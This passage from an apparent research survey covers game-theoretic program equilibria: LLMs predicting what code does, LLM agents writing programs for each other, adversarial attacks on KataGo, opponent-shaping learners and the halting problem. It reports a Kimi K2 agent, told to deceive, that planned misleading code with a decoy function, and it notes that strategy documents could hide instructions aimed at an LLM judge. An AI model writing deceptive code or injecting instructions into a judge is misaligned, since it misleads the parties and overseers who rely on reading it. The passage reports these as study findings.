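OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so 88% does not show the limit of the method. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,328 C programs. The models had to predict whether each program would halt on every input, a question that no algorithm can answer for all programs. Both models scored between 0.96 and 0.98 out of 1 on a scale that penalises missed cases and false alarms. Accuracy fell as the programs got longer.

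Both tests are easier than a program game in one respect, because the programs in them do not read the model. In SPARC, the opponent always cooperates, so the model never has to predict a program that predicts the model.

### Agents that rewrite their programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs for each other to read. They used Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model from July 2025. Each match had ten stages. In every stage, both agents wrote a plan in ordinary language and turned it into a Python program, and the programs played ten rounds against each other. Before writing, each agent saw the history of the match and the opponent's program from the previous stage.

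The agents received one of three instructions:

- **Payoff-maximising:** get the highest score.
- **Cooperative:** get the highest score in the most cooperative way available, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but defend against exploitation.
- **Deceptive:** get the highest score, and mislead the opponent where that helps. The instruction reminded the agent that the opponent would see its code.

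They played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid that always contains one red and one blue coin. Each player has a colour. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

All three types generally did best against cooperative agents, which the deceptive and payoff-maximising agents exploited moderately. Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents in either game. Payoff-maximisers were the strongest in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by pairing.

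Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. In its classification, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences, deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only deceptive agents used feints with any frequency. But GPT-4o could read the agents' written plans, and the opponents could not. Its count of feints therefore shows how often agents meant to mislead, and is only weak evidence of how often they succeeded.

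By the ninth stage of a Coin Game, one deceptive agent had worked out that its opponent followed a fixed rule for choosing which coin to chase. It planned to simulate the opponent's next step for each of its own possible moves and pick the move with the best result. To hide this, it planned to copy the opponent's helper functions so that its code looked "harmless and familiar", add a decoy function that seemed to choose moves by a simple rule, and write comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule.

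The finished program contains the simulation and the copied functions, but neither the decoy nor the comments. The instructions forbade comments, which explains part of the difference. Anyone who reads the program closely can see that it looks one step ahead. The example is good evidence that a 2025 model would plan to write misleading code when told to, but not that it could carry out the plan.

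The design also gave agents an easier way to mislead. An opponent's model saw a program only after that program had played, so an agent could submit a different one in the next stage. The programs did receive the opponent's current code, but they had to examine it with ordinary text processing instead of a language model. They did this most in the first stage and much less afterwards, relying increasingly on the opponent's moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat.

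Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used average payoffs to simulate a population of the three types. A type became more common when it earned more than the population average, and less common when it earned less. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximisers always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable, and the starting mixture determined which one emerged.

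The paper describes these results as approximate program equilibria, which seems generous. The simulation compares only three instructions given to one model, so a fourth instruction, or a human programmer, might produce a program that earns more.

CliqueBot defects when its opponent's text differs from its own by a single space. To address this weakness, researchers in a smaller experiment asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, not only identical ones, using tools such as keyword searches. In ten matches between independently written programs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the instructions suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat programs would cooperate without comparing any code, so the similarity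 tests may have contributed little.

### Writing a best response to known code

Instead of asking a model whether Bob's program will cooperate, Alice can ask it to write the best reply. Lin and colleagues turned this into a procedure for two agents, using o4-mini:

1. Keep one agent's program fixed and give its code to the model.
2. Have the model write a program for the other agent.
3. Run the new program, first to find errors and then to see how well it does against the fixed one.
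4. Turn the results into written feedback, use the feedback to improve the model's instructions, and try again.
5. After several attempts, switch roles. At the end, keep the pair of programs with the highest combined score.

The procedure quickly found the best outcome in all three games it was tested on. Both players always receive the same payoff in these games. In one of them, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action, but each loses 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second.

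The procedure was less reliable in a foraging game, where two agents move around a grid and must stand next to a piece of food to pick it up together. Some attempts came close to the best known score of about 0.55, but the average score fluctuated widely and dropped in the later steps, and some programs didn't run. The procedure returned the pair of programs from the sixteenth step because it had scored highest.

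Neither player in these games has any reason to exploit the other. Lin and colleagues say that sharing complete code makes sense when nobody gains from deception, or when one system plays both sides of a contest to find an equilibrium. They also present the procedure as a practical form of program equilibrium, but only the model that writes the programs sees the other player's code. The finished programs don't take each other's code as input, so in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma the procedure should lead to mutual defection, as in the ordinary game.

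Two studies of competitive games suggest that having the opponent's code is less useful than it sounds. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs for a 1,000-round game of rock-paper-scissors. The model received different kinds of information about the programs it had to beat. The researchers then tested the results against 43 programs, mostly from old competitions, and subtracted each one's worst loss from its average winnings:

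| What the model received | One attempt | With revisions after losses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the opponents | −479 | not reported |
| The opponents' source code | −54 | 122 |
| A summary in ordinary language | 64 | 68 |

The code was the most useful input when the model could test its program and try again. With a single attempt, a summary worked better, although the score of −54 varied enormously between runs. Hennes and colleagues suggest that a single pass is not enough to take in many programs at once.

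*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) let three models see their opponents' previous code in Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. GPT-5's share of wins rose by 7.8 percentage points to 74.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.5. GPT-5 looked at the code in only 12.8% of rounds, compared with 99.3% for Claude, so reading an opponent's code often does not guarantee that a model can exploit it.

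### Strategies in ordinary language

If a language model interprets the programs, the players may not need to write them in code. In Glass's Open-Strategy Dictator Game, each player submits a short document in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, receives an endowment of 60 and either splits it equally with the recipient, who has no say, or keeps all of it. A language model reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies for this recipient.

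The value of money in the game is logarithmic, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing lowers the dictator's score by about 0.68 points and raises the recipient's by about 3.43. So a player can share with five others without losing points overall if this persuades one more dictator to share in return.

The main tournament had nine entries totaling only about 500 words. Each played both roles against every entry, including itself, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

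| Entry | When it shares as dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The recipient would share with Mirror | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | The recipient is cooperative, but not overly generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | The recipient would share with an unconditional cooperator | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | The recipient reciprocates cooperation | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | The recipient seems kind or cooperative | 55.6 |
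| Universalizability | Copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | The recipient's decisions depend on whom it faces | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. For each of the bottom six entries, some other entry did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The ranking depends on who entered, and most entries were some kind of conditional cooperator. If every player were Selfish, no single player would gain by switching, just as mutual defection remains an equilibrium in program games.

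Players that read each other's strategies correctly can still fail to cooperate if they disagree about whom to punish. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperation, yet they take from each other. The coalition takes from Generous because Generous supports defectors, and Chivalry takes from anyone who takes from Generous. When Glass simulated a population under strong competition, about 80% of random starting mixtures ended with equal shares of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and almost no Generous players. In the rest, Chivalry and Generous survived together.

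Mirror's rule is circular when Mirror meets a copy of itself. Each shares if the other would, so mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with the text. Opus 4.6, the judge, had to resolve this when Mirror met Universalizability, because it had to work out what a population of Mirrors would do. It compared Mirror with tit for tat and concluded that the Mirrors would share. Glass says this is probably what someone writing such a rule would want, but acknowledges that the judge made this choice and that it does not follow from the strategies alone.

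Other judges mostly agreed with Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision in 79 of the 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. The disagreements were over fine distinctions, such as whether an entry was supporting defectors. In eight of Fable 5's cases, a safety filter flagged Chivalry's harmless document as a cybersecurity risk, and another model had to judge those cases instead.

The judge both reads and carries out each document, so a player can't describe one strategy and follow another. A document could still contain instructions aimed at the judge. *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a forum post from November 2025, announced the tournament, and a reader of the post predicted that it would become a contest in writing such instructions. The organiser replied that a person checks the entries and rejects clear attempts. The tournament therefore tests cooperation among players who aren't attacking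 the judge.

### Code written to mislead a reader

Suppose Alice submits ReaderBot, and its model is right 88% of the time whatever Bob submits. If Bob's program cooperates, he averages 0.88 × 3 = 2.64. If it defects, he averages 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48. Cooperating is better for him whenever the model's accuracy is above 5/7, or about 71%, so even a mediocre reader could support cooperation if its errors were random and Bob couldn't influence them.

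But the 88% figure is an average over programs that people wrote to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, not to fool a language model. Bob can choose his program, and he needs only one defecting program that the model classifies as a cooperator. If he has access to the same model, he can test drafts until one passes. If the model misclassifies one defecting draft in eight, he will need about eight attempts on average. He can then expect close to 5 points, and Alice close to 0.

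DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so making more attempts to exploit it would not help. Its only mistake is to defect against some programs that cooperate, whereas ReaderBot can make that mistake and can also cooperate with programs that defect.

Misleading names can fool a reader. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a model that had to trace a Java program containing a method called `binomialCoefficient`. Based on the name, the model applied the textbook formula instead of following the code. The name was accurate, so the shortcut gave the right answer, but it would have failed if the method had computed something else.

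In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured how much models depend on names. They replaced the names in programs without changing what the programs did, and asked models to predict the output. First-attempt accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. These drops are much larger than o4-mini's on SPARC, perhaps because SPARC requires only a yes or no, while this test required the exact output.

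Alice can defend herself by removing comments and scrambling names before the model sees the code. This would remove any instructions in the comments about what the model should answer, and on SPARC it lowered the better models' scores by only a few points. Bob could still deceive the model through the structure of his program, for example by making its action depend on a long calculation that a computer finishes instantly but a reader is likely to get wrong. Running the program would expose this trick, so a model that can run code as well as read it would be harder to fool.

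Asking the model several times also reduces some errors. Sultan and colleagues had each model judge a program ten times and recorded "unknown" unless all ten verdicts agreed. This caution was worthwhile because correctly predicting that a program halts earned 2 points, while wrongly predicting it lost 32. Under these rules, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat all but one of the leading specialised tools from a 2025 competition, although the models used more expensive computation. ReaderBot could likewise defect unless ten readings agreed. This would reduce accidental mistakes, but Bob is looking for a program that the model misjudges every time.

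A stronger safeguard is to have the language model look for a proof and accept it only if it passes an ordinary proof checker. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, the proof language Lean can check machine-written proofs independently. Even if Bob misleads the model, it can't produce a valid proof of something false. He can only make it miss a proof, in which case Alice's program defects.

Requiring proof excludes some correct predictions. When a model in Sultan and colleagues' test predicted that a program might run forever, it also had to describe an endless path through the code, which a separate tool then checked. GPT-5 gave a valid description for only 41% of the non-halting programs it had identified correctly. Models have since improved at formal proof, but the AI agents in Duclaux and colleagues' project had two months and guidance from researchers, while a program in a tournament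 may have ten seconds.

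## When the program is a neural network

A trained neural network contains very little code in the ordinary sense. A short program multiplies and adds numbers, applies a simple function to the results, and repeats this layer after layer. Almost everything distinctive about the network's behaviour comes from its weights. The short program and the weights are the network's complete source code, and anyone who has both can calculate what the network will do with any input, at least if its output doesn't vary at random.

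Reading a neural network's weights is much harder than reading source code. Lin and colleagues give three reasons why one agent can't simply take another's weights as input. A network has millions of weights, they have no structure that a reader could follow, and many different lists of weights produce the same behaviour.

Two neural networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. Suppose Bob submits a network with a layer of 32 units, each with different input weights. If he swaps two of the units along with all their connections, the network's list of weights changes but its output doesn't. He can arrange the 32 units in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. A version of CliqueBot that compared weights would cooperate with only one of these arrangements and defect against the rest.

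Proofs about a neural network's behavior are also hard to find. One line of CooperateBot's code shows that it always cooperates, but a network rarely has a single part that shows so clearly what it will do.

An agent can use another agent's weights without understanding them. It can run the network, use calculus to work out how changing the weights would affect the network's behaviour, or try to find the parts of the network that produce a particular behaviour. Running the network has produced the most striking results.

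### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a free program, plays Go far better than any human. Its neural network takes a position as input and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo searches through possible continuations before it moves. The number of "visits" measures the amount of search and is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines.

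During search, KataGo uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves. This amounts to assuming that the opponent wants to win and plays as well as KataGo does. The method is close to goal-based modelling, and it works well against strong players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that made no such assumption. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Whenever its search reached a position where KataGo would move, it sampled a move from the probabilities KataGo's network gave for that position. As the opponent began to win, the researchers switched to later versions of KataGo and then allowed KataGo more search.

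The attackers could query KataGo's network on any position. Its weights are public, but the attackers chose not to read them or calculate gradients through the network. They call this grey-box access.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

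Researchers repeated the attack against a patched version of the Go program KataGo and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99%, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search | Attacker's wins |
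|---|---|
| None, patched version | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 visits, patched version | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 4,096 visits, original version | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million visits, original version | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million visits, original version | 72% of 50 games |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits. With 10 million, it needs more than an hour per move, even on a powerful home computer.

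The attacker beat KataGo even though it trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and human amateurs beat it easily. Someone predicting KataGo's moves from its goal of winning and its ability to outplay professionals would expect it to save a large group that an amateur could save. That prediction is wrong in nearly every game against the attacker. Running a copy of KataGo's network gives the right prediction, because the copy also fails to save the group.

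The experiment doesn't show exactly how much the queries during search contributed, because the attacker also learned from playing against KataGo. A similar, later attacker won 81% of its games with search and 13% without it, but removing search takes away all lookahead as well as the queries. The predictions didn't have to be exact. The attacker predicted KataGo's moves straight from the network, as if KataGo never searched, and still beat versions that searched a great deal. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search inside the attacker's search. This helped an earlier attacker but was extremely slow, and in the limited tests they could run, it didn't improve the strongest one.

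The researchers needed access to the network to find the weakness, but not to use it afterwards. One of them, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The attacker, with no further training, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would not be expected to win any games against such programs.

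### Defences and new attacks

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. After that, the original attacker won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version that used 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new professional-level Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, while a vision transformer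 can relate distant parts directly.

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Long ring, many stones one move from capture | 512 | 81% |
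| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

In a new kind of mistake called the "gift", KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under that rule and its network's input marks each move the rule forbids.

The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers most of the time when it had at least some search. The attacker that won 81% of games against it at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But making that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program. To a human, the new rings hardly differ from the old ones and are just as easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on one version did not carry over reliably to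 the next.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes little computing power, but anticipating new ones is difficult. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. They suggest finding attacks faster, so that a defender can train against many more of them. They also suggest using programs that keep adapting while an opponent is learning to exploit them. The second remedy is unavailable in a program game, because Bob has to submit a finished program and Alice can then test her replies against it for as long as she likes.

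In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so these experiments show that running a network helps an opponent exploit it, but not whether access to a network's parameters can also help two players cooperate.

### Learning through an opponent's parameters

Neural networks usually learn by gradient ascent. The learner calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would increase its payoff, changes the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats. If Alice and Bob both learn this way in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each treating the other as fixed, they usually learn to defect.

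Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learner, called LOLA after the paper's title, that takes the opponent's learning into account. Let *a* be Alice's parameter, *b* Bob's, and *V*ᴀ and *V*ʙ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner in Alice's place tries to increase *V*ᴀ(*a*, *b*). LOLA tries to increase *V*ᴀ(*a*, *b* + Δ*b*), where Δ*b* is the step that Bob is about to take:

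Δ*b* = η × ∂*V*ʙ/∂*b*

Here η is the size of Bob's step, and the fraction is the rate at which his payoff rises with his parameter. His step depends on *a* too, because Alice's behaviour affects what pays for him. LOLA therefore adds a term to Alice's usual gradient:

η × (∂*V*ᴀ/∂*b*) × (∂²*V*ʙ/∂*a*∂*b*)

The first fraction measures how much Alice gains when Bob's parameter rises. The second measures how much a change in her parameter alters the direction of his learning. Alice moves towards parameters that make Bob learn what is good for her. She needs his parameters to calculate both fractions.

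In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2, two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, while two ordinary learners averaged −1.98. The LOLA learners behaved like tit for tat 81% of the time.

Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA with neural networks in the Coin Game, the game with red and blue coins. Ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA learners with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from each other's moves. Many different lists of weights produce the same moves, so a learner can never tell from the moves alone which list its opponent has, and the estimates added noise to the calculation.

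LOLA has a flaw that resembles the circularity in program games. It treats the opponent as an ordinary learner, which is wrong when the opponent also uses LOLA. Each agent then updates as if it could steer the other without adapting in return, which *COLA* (2022) calls "arrogant" behaviour. LOLA's updates also depend on how the parameters encode a strategy, so two agents that behave identically can learn differently. According to *LOQA* (2024), a 2022 method called POLA removes this dependence, at least in an idealised form.

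In Foerster and colleagues' games, the agents use each other's parameters only for learning. While playing, they respond to earlier moves. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, combined LOLA with a one-shot game in which each player can also predict the other's action before choosing its own. Four learned probabilities describe each player:

- how often it predicts the opponent instead of acting without a prediction;
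- how often it cooperates when it makes no prediction;
- how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation;
- how often it cooperates after predicting defection.

Each player must act without a prediction at least one time in 1,000, so chains of predictions end, as they do for εGroundedFairBot. With the right four probabilities, a player in Hutter's game would be almost exactly εGroundedFairBot.

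Ordinary learners always ended up defecting. LOLA learners cooperated almost every time when they assumed that the opponent's steps were about three times their actual size. With an accurate assumption, they still averaged around 29 points, where mutual cooperation gave 30 and mutual defection 10. These learners only partly came to resemble εGroundedFairBot. Both learners almost always cooperated after predicting cooperation, but the one with the slightly higher payoff also defected fairly often when it made no prediction. The other fairly often acted without a prediction, and it sometimes cooperated even after predicting defection.

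Cooperation between ordinary learners didn't last even when Hutter started both close to εGroundedFairBot. Suppose Bob's program nearly always copies the action it predicts, but occasionally acts at random. Alice then does slightly better by always cooperating than by copying him, because copying one of his random defections can provoke another. So she gradually stops responding to what he does. Bob loses his reason to cooperate, and after a few hundred steps cooperation begins to decline. A LOLA learner in Alice's place avoids this because it anticipates that Bob would learn to take advantage of it.

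The same method does much worse in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In Hutter's version, both get 30 if both swerve and lose 30 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. When two ordinary learners play, one learns always to swerve and the other always to go straight. LOLA learners can try to force each other to swerve, and both may go straight if they use a simplified version of the calculation and assume a large step. Seeing how the opponent learns helps when both players want the same outcome, but when they prefer different outcomes, it also lets each try to force the one it prefers.

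Later research showed that agents can learn to influence each other without this calculus. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes methods that let one agent observe how its actions affect an opponent's updates over many rounds. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) took an even simpler approach, training agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, half the time against other learning agents and half the time against simple strategies with randomly chosen probabilities. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced, and they learned to cooperate with each other.

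Weis and colleagues then told the agents who they were playing. An agent facing a simple strategy received that strategy's exact probabilities, and an agent facing another learner received a signal that its opponent was a learner. The agents ended up defecting against each other.

The researchers attribute this to how the agents adapt. An agent that doesn't know its opponent has to work out the opponent's strategy during the game and adjust to it. Other agents can exploit this by making cooperation its best option while keeping more than an equal share for themselves. When two agents both try this, they push each other towards cooperation. An agent that already knows its opponent's strategy doesn't need to adapt during the game, so this pressure disappears.

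The result shows that extra information about some opponents can destroy cooperation with others. The learners never received each other's parameters, so we can't conclude that they would defect if they could read them.

### When selfish learning leads to cooperation

Todorov and colleagues study a setting in which ordinary gradient ascent is enough, with no attempt to predict the opponent's learning. Each player chooses one number, *a* for Alice and *b* for Bob, and both numbers affect both players' behaviour:

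Alice cooperates with probability σ(*a* + γ*b*)

Bob cooperates with probability σ(*b* + γ*a*)

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It is ½ when *x* is 0, close to 1 when *x* is large, and close to 0 when *x* is very negative. The coupling γ (gamma) sets how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, neither player responds to the other, and the game is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

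Suppose both numbers start at 0, so that both players cooperate half the time, and Alice considers raising *a* by 0.1. The slope of σ at this point is ¼, which gives two effects:

1. Alice's own probability of cooperating rises by about 0.025. Cooperating instead of defecting costs her 2 points if Bob cooperates and 1 if he defects, or 1.5 on average, so she loses 0.0375.
2. Bob's probability of cooperating rises by about 0.025γ. His cooperation is worth 3 points to her if she cooperates and 4 if she defects, or 3.5 on average, so she gains 0.0875γ.

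The gain is larger than the loss when γ is above 0.0375/0.0875, or 3/7. Below this threshold, selfish learners that start near the midpoint move towards defection, and above it they move towards cooperation. With the usual letters for the payoffs, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for a lone defector and *S* for its victim, the threshold is:

γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*)

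Todorov and colleagues checked the formula by simulating learning at 100 values of γ in four games, with 20 random starting points for each value. The switch happened near the predicted threshold in every game. In a harsher Prisoner's Dilemma, with 6 points for a lone defector and 2 for mutual defection, the threshold rises to 5/7.

Learning to cooperate doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. The players in these experiments could choose any number from −5 to 5. Suppose Bob has chosen 5, the most cooperative setting, and Alice considers switching from 5 to −5:

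| Coupling γ | Alice's payoff at 5 | Alice's payoff at −5 | Alice cooperates at −5 | Bob cooperates if Alice is at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 4.96 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 18% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 3.00 | 0.31 | 92% | 8% |

At γ = 0.7, Alice gains almost one point by switching, so two players at 5 are not in equilibrium. She would never find this gain by gradient ascent, because a small step down from 5 slightly lowers her payoff. At γ = 1.5, switching greatly lowers her payoff, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

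Oddly, when coupling is strong (γ above 1), as in the last row, Bob's number affects Alice's behaviour more than her own does. By choosing −5, Alice hardly makes herself defect, but she makes Bob defect almost every time. Each player is largely choosing the other's action, so it isn't surprising that selfish players choose cooperation.

The coupling is also part of the rules in this model. Bob can't ignore Alice's number, whereas in an ordinary program game he could submit a program that always defects. Todorov and colleagues relaxed this by having a small neural network determine each player's behaviour and letting it learn the coupling. Players that began with a coupling of 1.5 kept cooperating, but players whose networks initially gave no direct weight to either number did not reliably learn to cooperate. Something similar probably explains why Hutter's ordinary learners defected. At first,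 their predictions barely affected how likely they were to cooperate, so neither had much to gain by being predictably cooperative.

When each player has only one number, that number's role is clear, but in a large network nobody can identify a single weight as the coupling. Todorov and colleagues leave partial or noisy access to the parameters for future work.

### Predicting behaviour from inside the network

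In principle, a predictor who understands the weights can learn things about the network that would take far too long to discover by running it. In the coupling game, for example, if both players choose 5 and γ is 1.5, Bob's program cooperates with probability σ(12.5), so it defects about four times in a million. Alice can calculate this at once from the two numbers. If she could only run the program, she would need about 270,000 runs on average to see one defection. After 10,000 runs, there would still be a 96% chance that she had seen none.

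A large network has no such short formula, and its rare behaviour often depends on a rare input. KataGo loses to the ring attack nearly every time, but the attack almost never comes up in normal play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had trained with it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Watching ordinary games therefore gave a misleading picture of how KataGo could fail. A search for ways to make it lose found the attack without anyone examining the network's weights.

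Wang and colleagues looked inside the network afterwards. They compared its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output, for two positions that were identical except for one stone, which closed a ring in one position and was missing in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate grids of numbers covering the board) differed sharply. A version of KataGo that had trained against the attack also differed from the original mainly in these channels.

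This is good evidence that the channels are linked to the weakness, but not that they cause it. It is much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the weakness from the weights, since the researchers knew which positions to compare because their attacker had already found them. Someone starting from the weights alone would have had to suspect that rings were a problem, or recognise a few unusual channels as a flaw without knowing what they were for.

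An explanation based on the network's structure can also be plausible and wrong. KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule breaks down for large groups. If so, a vision transformer might have avoided the problem. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost most of its games to a ring attack, and even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and rarely has a reason to explore positions it wouldn't choose.

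## What complete knowledge of a program leaves unsettled

Large neural networks are hard to predict partly because nobody can read their weights well, though better methods may change that. But even someone who understood every line of a short, clear program would face other limits. Some programs take too long to predict, and some are built to make any prediction about them false. An agent that correctly predicts its opponent can also lose to one that doesn't try to predict at all.

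### Programs that no single method can predict

The best-known limit is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone offers a function `halts(p, x)` that supposedly always gives the right answer about program *p* and input *x*. Anyone can use it to write this program:

```
def Contrary(p):
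    if halts(p, p):
        while True: pass
    return "done"
```

When the program Contrary runs on its own text, it uses `halts` to predict whether it will stop, then does the opposite. If `halts` predicts that it will stop, Contrary enters the loop `while True: pass` and runs forever; otherwise, it stops. So any version of `halts` must be wrong about at least one program.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every question about what programs do, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. One question it covers is whether a program cooperates with CooperateBot. For any program *p*, we can write a new program that runs *p* to the end and then cooperates. The new program cooperates only if *p* stops, so a method that could always answer this question would also solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program is written,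 such as whether two programs' texts match, which CliqueBot can always check.

Both theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but they allow methods that are right about a great many programs and give no answer for the rest. *Decision Theories*, a forum post about an imaginary tournament between programs, recommends a prediction module that returns either a correct answer or "Unknown", whereas a careless one gets stuck or gives a wrong answer. DUPOC similarly defects when its search fails.

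The theorems also don't prevent anyone from predicting a program with a known time limit, because one can run it until it stops. Programs in a program game always halt, so an outside observer with enough time can find out what any two of them will do. The programs themselves may not have enough time, which matters a great deal when one of them is designed to be unpredictable.

### Doing the opposite of the prediction

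The philosopher Michael Scriven described an agent of this kind before research on program games began. His *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) considers a person who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. An insurer who turns down a driver with a terrible record reveals a prediction that the driver will crash again, and the driver may drive more carefully as a result. Even without this hint, a driver who knows everything the insurer knows about him can work out the prediction himself and then falsify it.

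Scriven's proof starts by assuming that the predictor's information implies that the person will choose a certain option. The person has the same information and enough time to draw the same conclusion, so he works out the prediction and chooses something else. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all.

Someone who can copy the prediction and do the opposite is never predicted correctly. If they instead chose at random between two options, a predictor would still guess right half the time.

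Reversing its first prediction does not help the predictor, because the person responds to the final prediction, however many times the predictor has revised it. A third party who knows the final prediction can rule out the predicted option, but this identifies the person's choice only when there are two options. Scriven adds that the person may also want to prove the third party wrong. Someone with *n* options can falsify up to *n* − 1 predictors at once by choosing an option that none of them named.

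The argument doesn't require a human being or free will. As *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* points out, a fully deterministic machine can do the opposite of whatever prediction it receives. A program that has its predictor's source code can run the predictor itself, so it doesn't need to receive the prediction.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the person being predicted can both have enough time to calculate. The predictor needs enough time to finish its prediction, since failing for lack of time would not show that the person is unpredictable in principle. The person needs enough time to reproduce that prediction. But the time each needs depends on how long the other calculates, and nothing guarantees that both can have enough.

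Suppose a contrarian program runs its predictor for up to 1,000 steps, does the opposite of whatever the predictor outputs, and cooperates if it runs out of time. If the predictor answers within 900 steps, its prediction will be wrong. A predictor with 2,000 steps can instead simulate the contrarian's whole run, find that it runs out of time, and correctly predict cooperation. The prediction is therefore correct only if the predictor runs for longer than the contrarian can simulate it.

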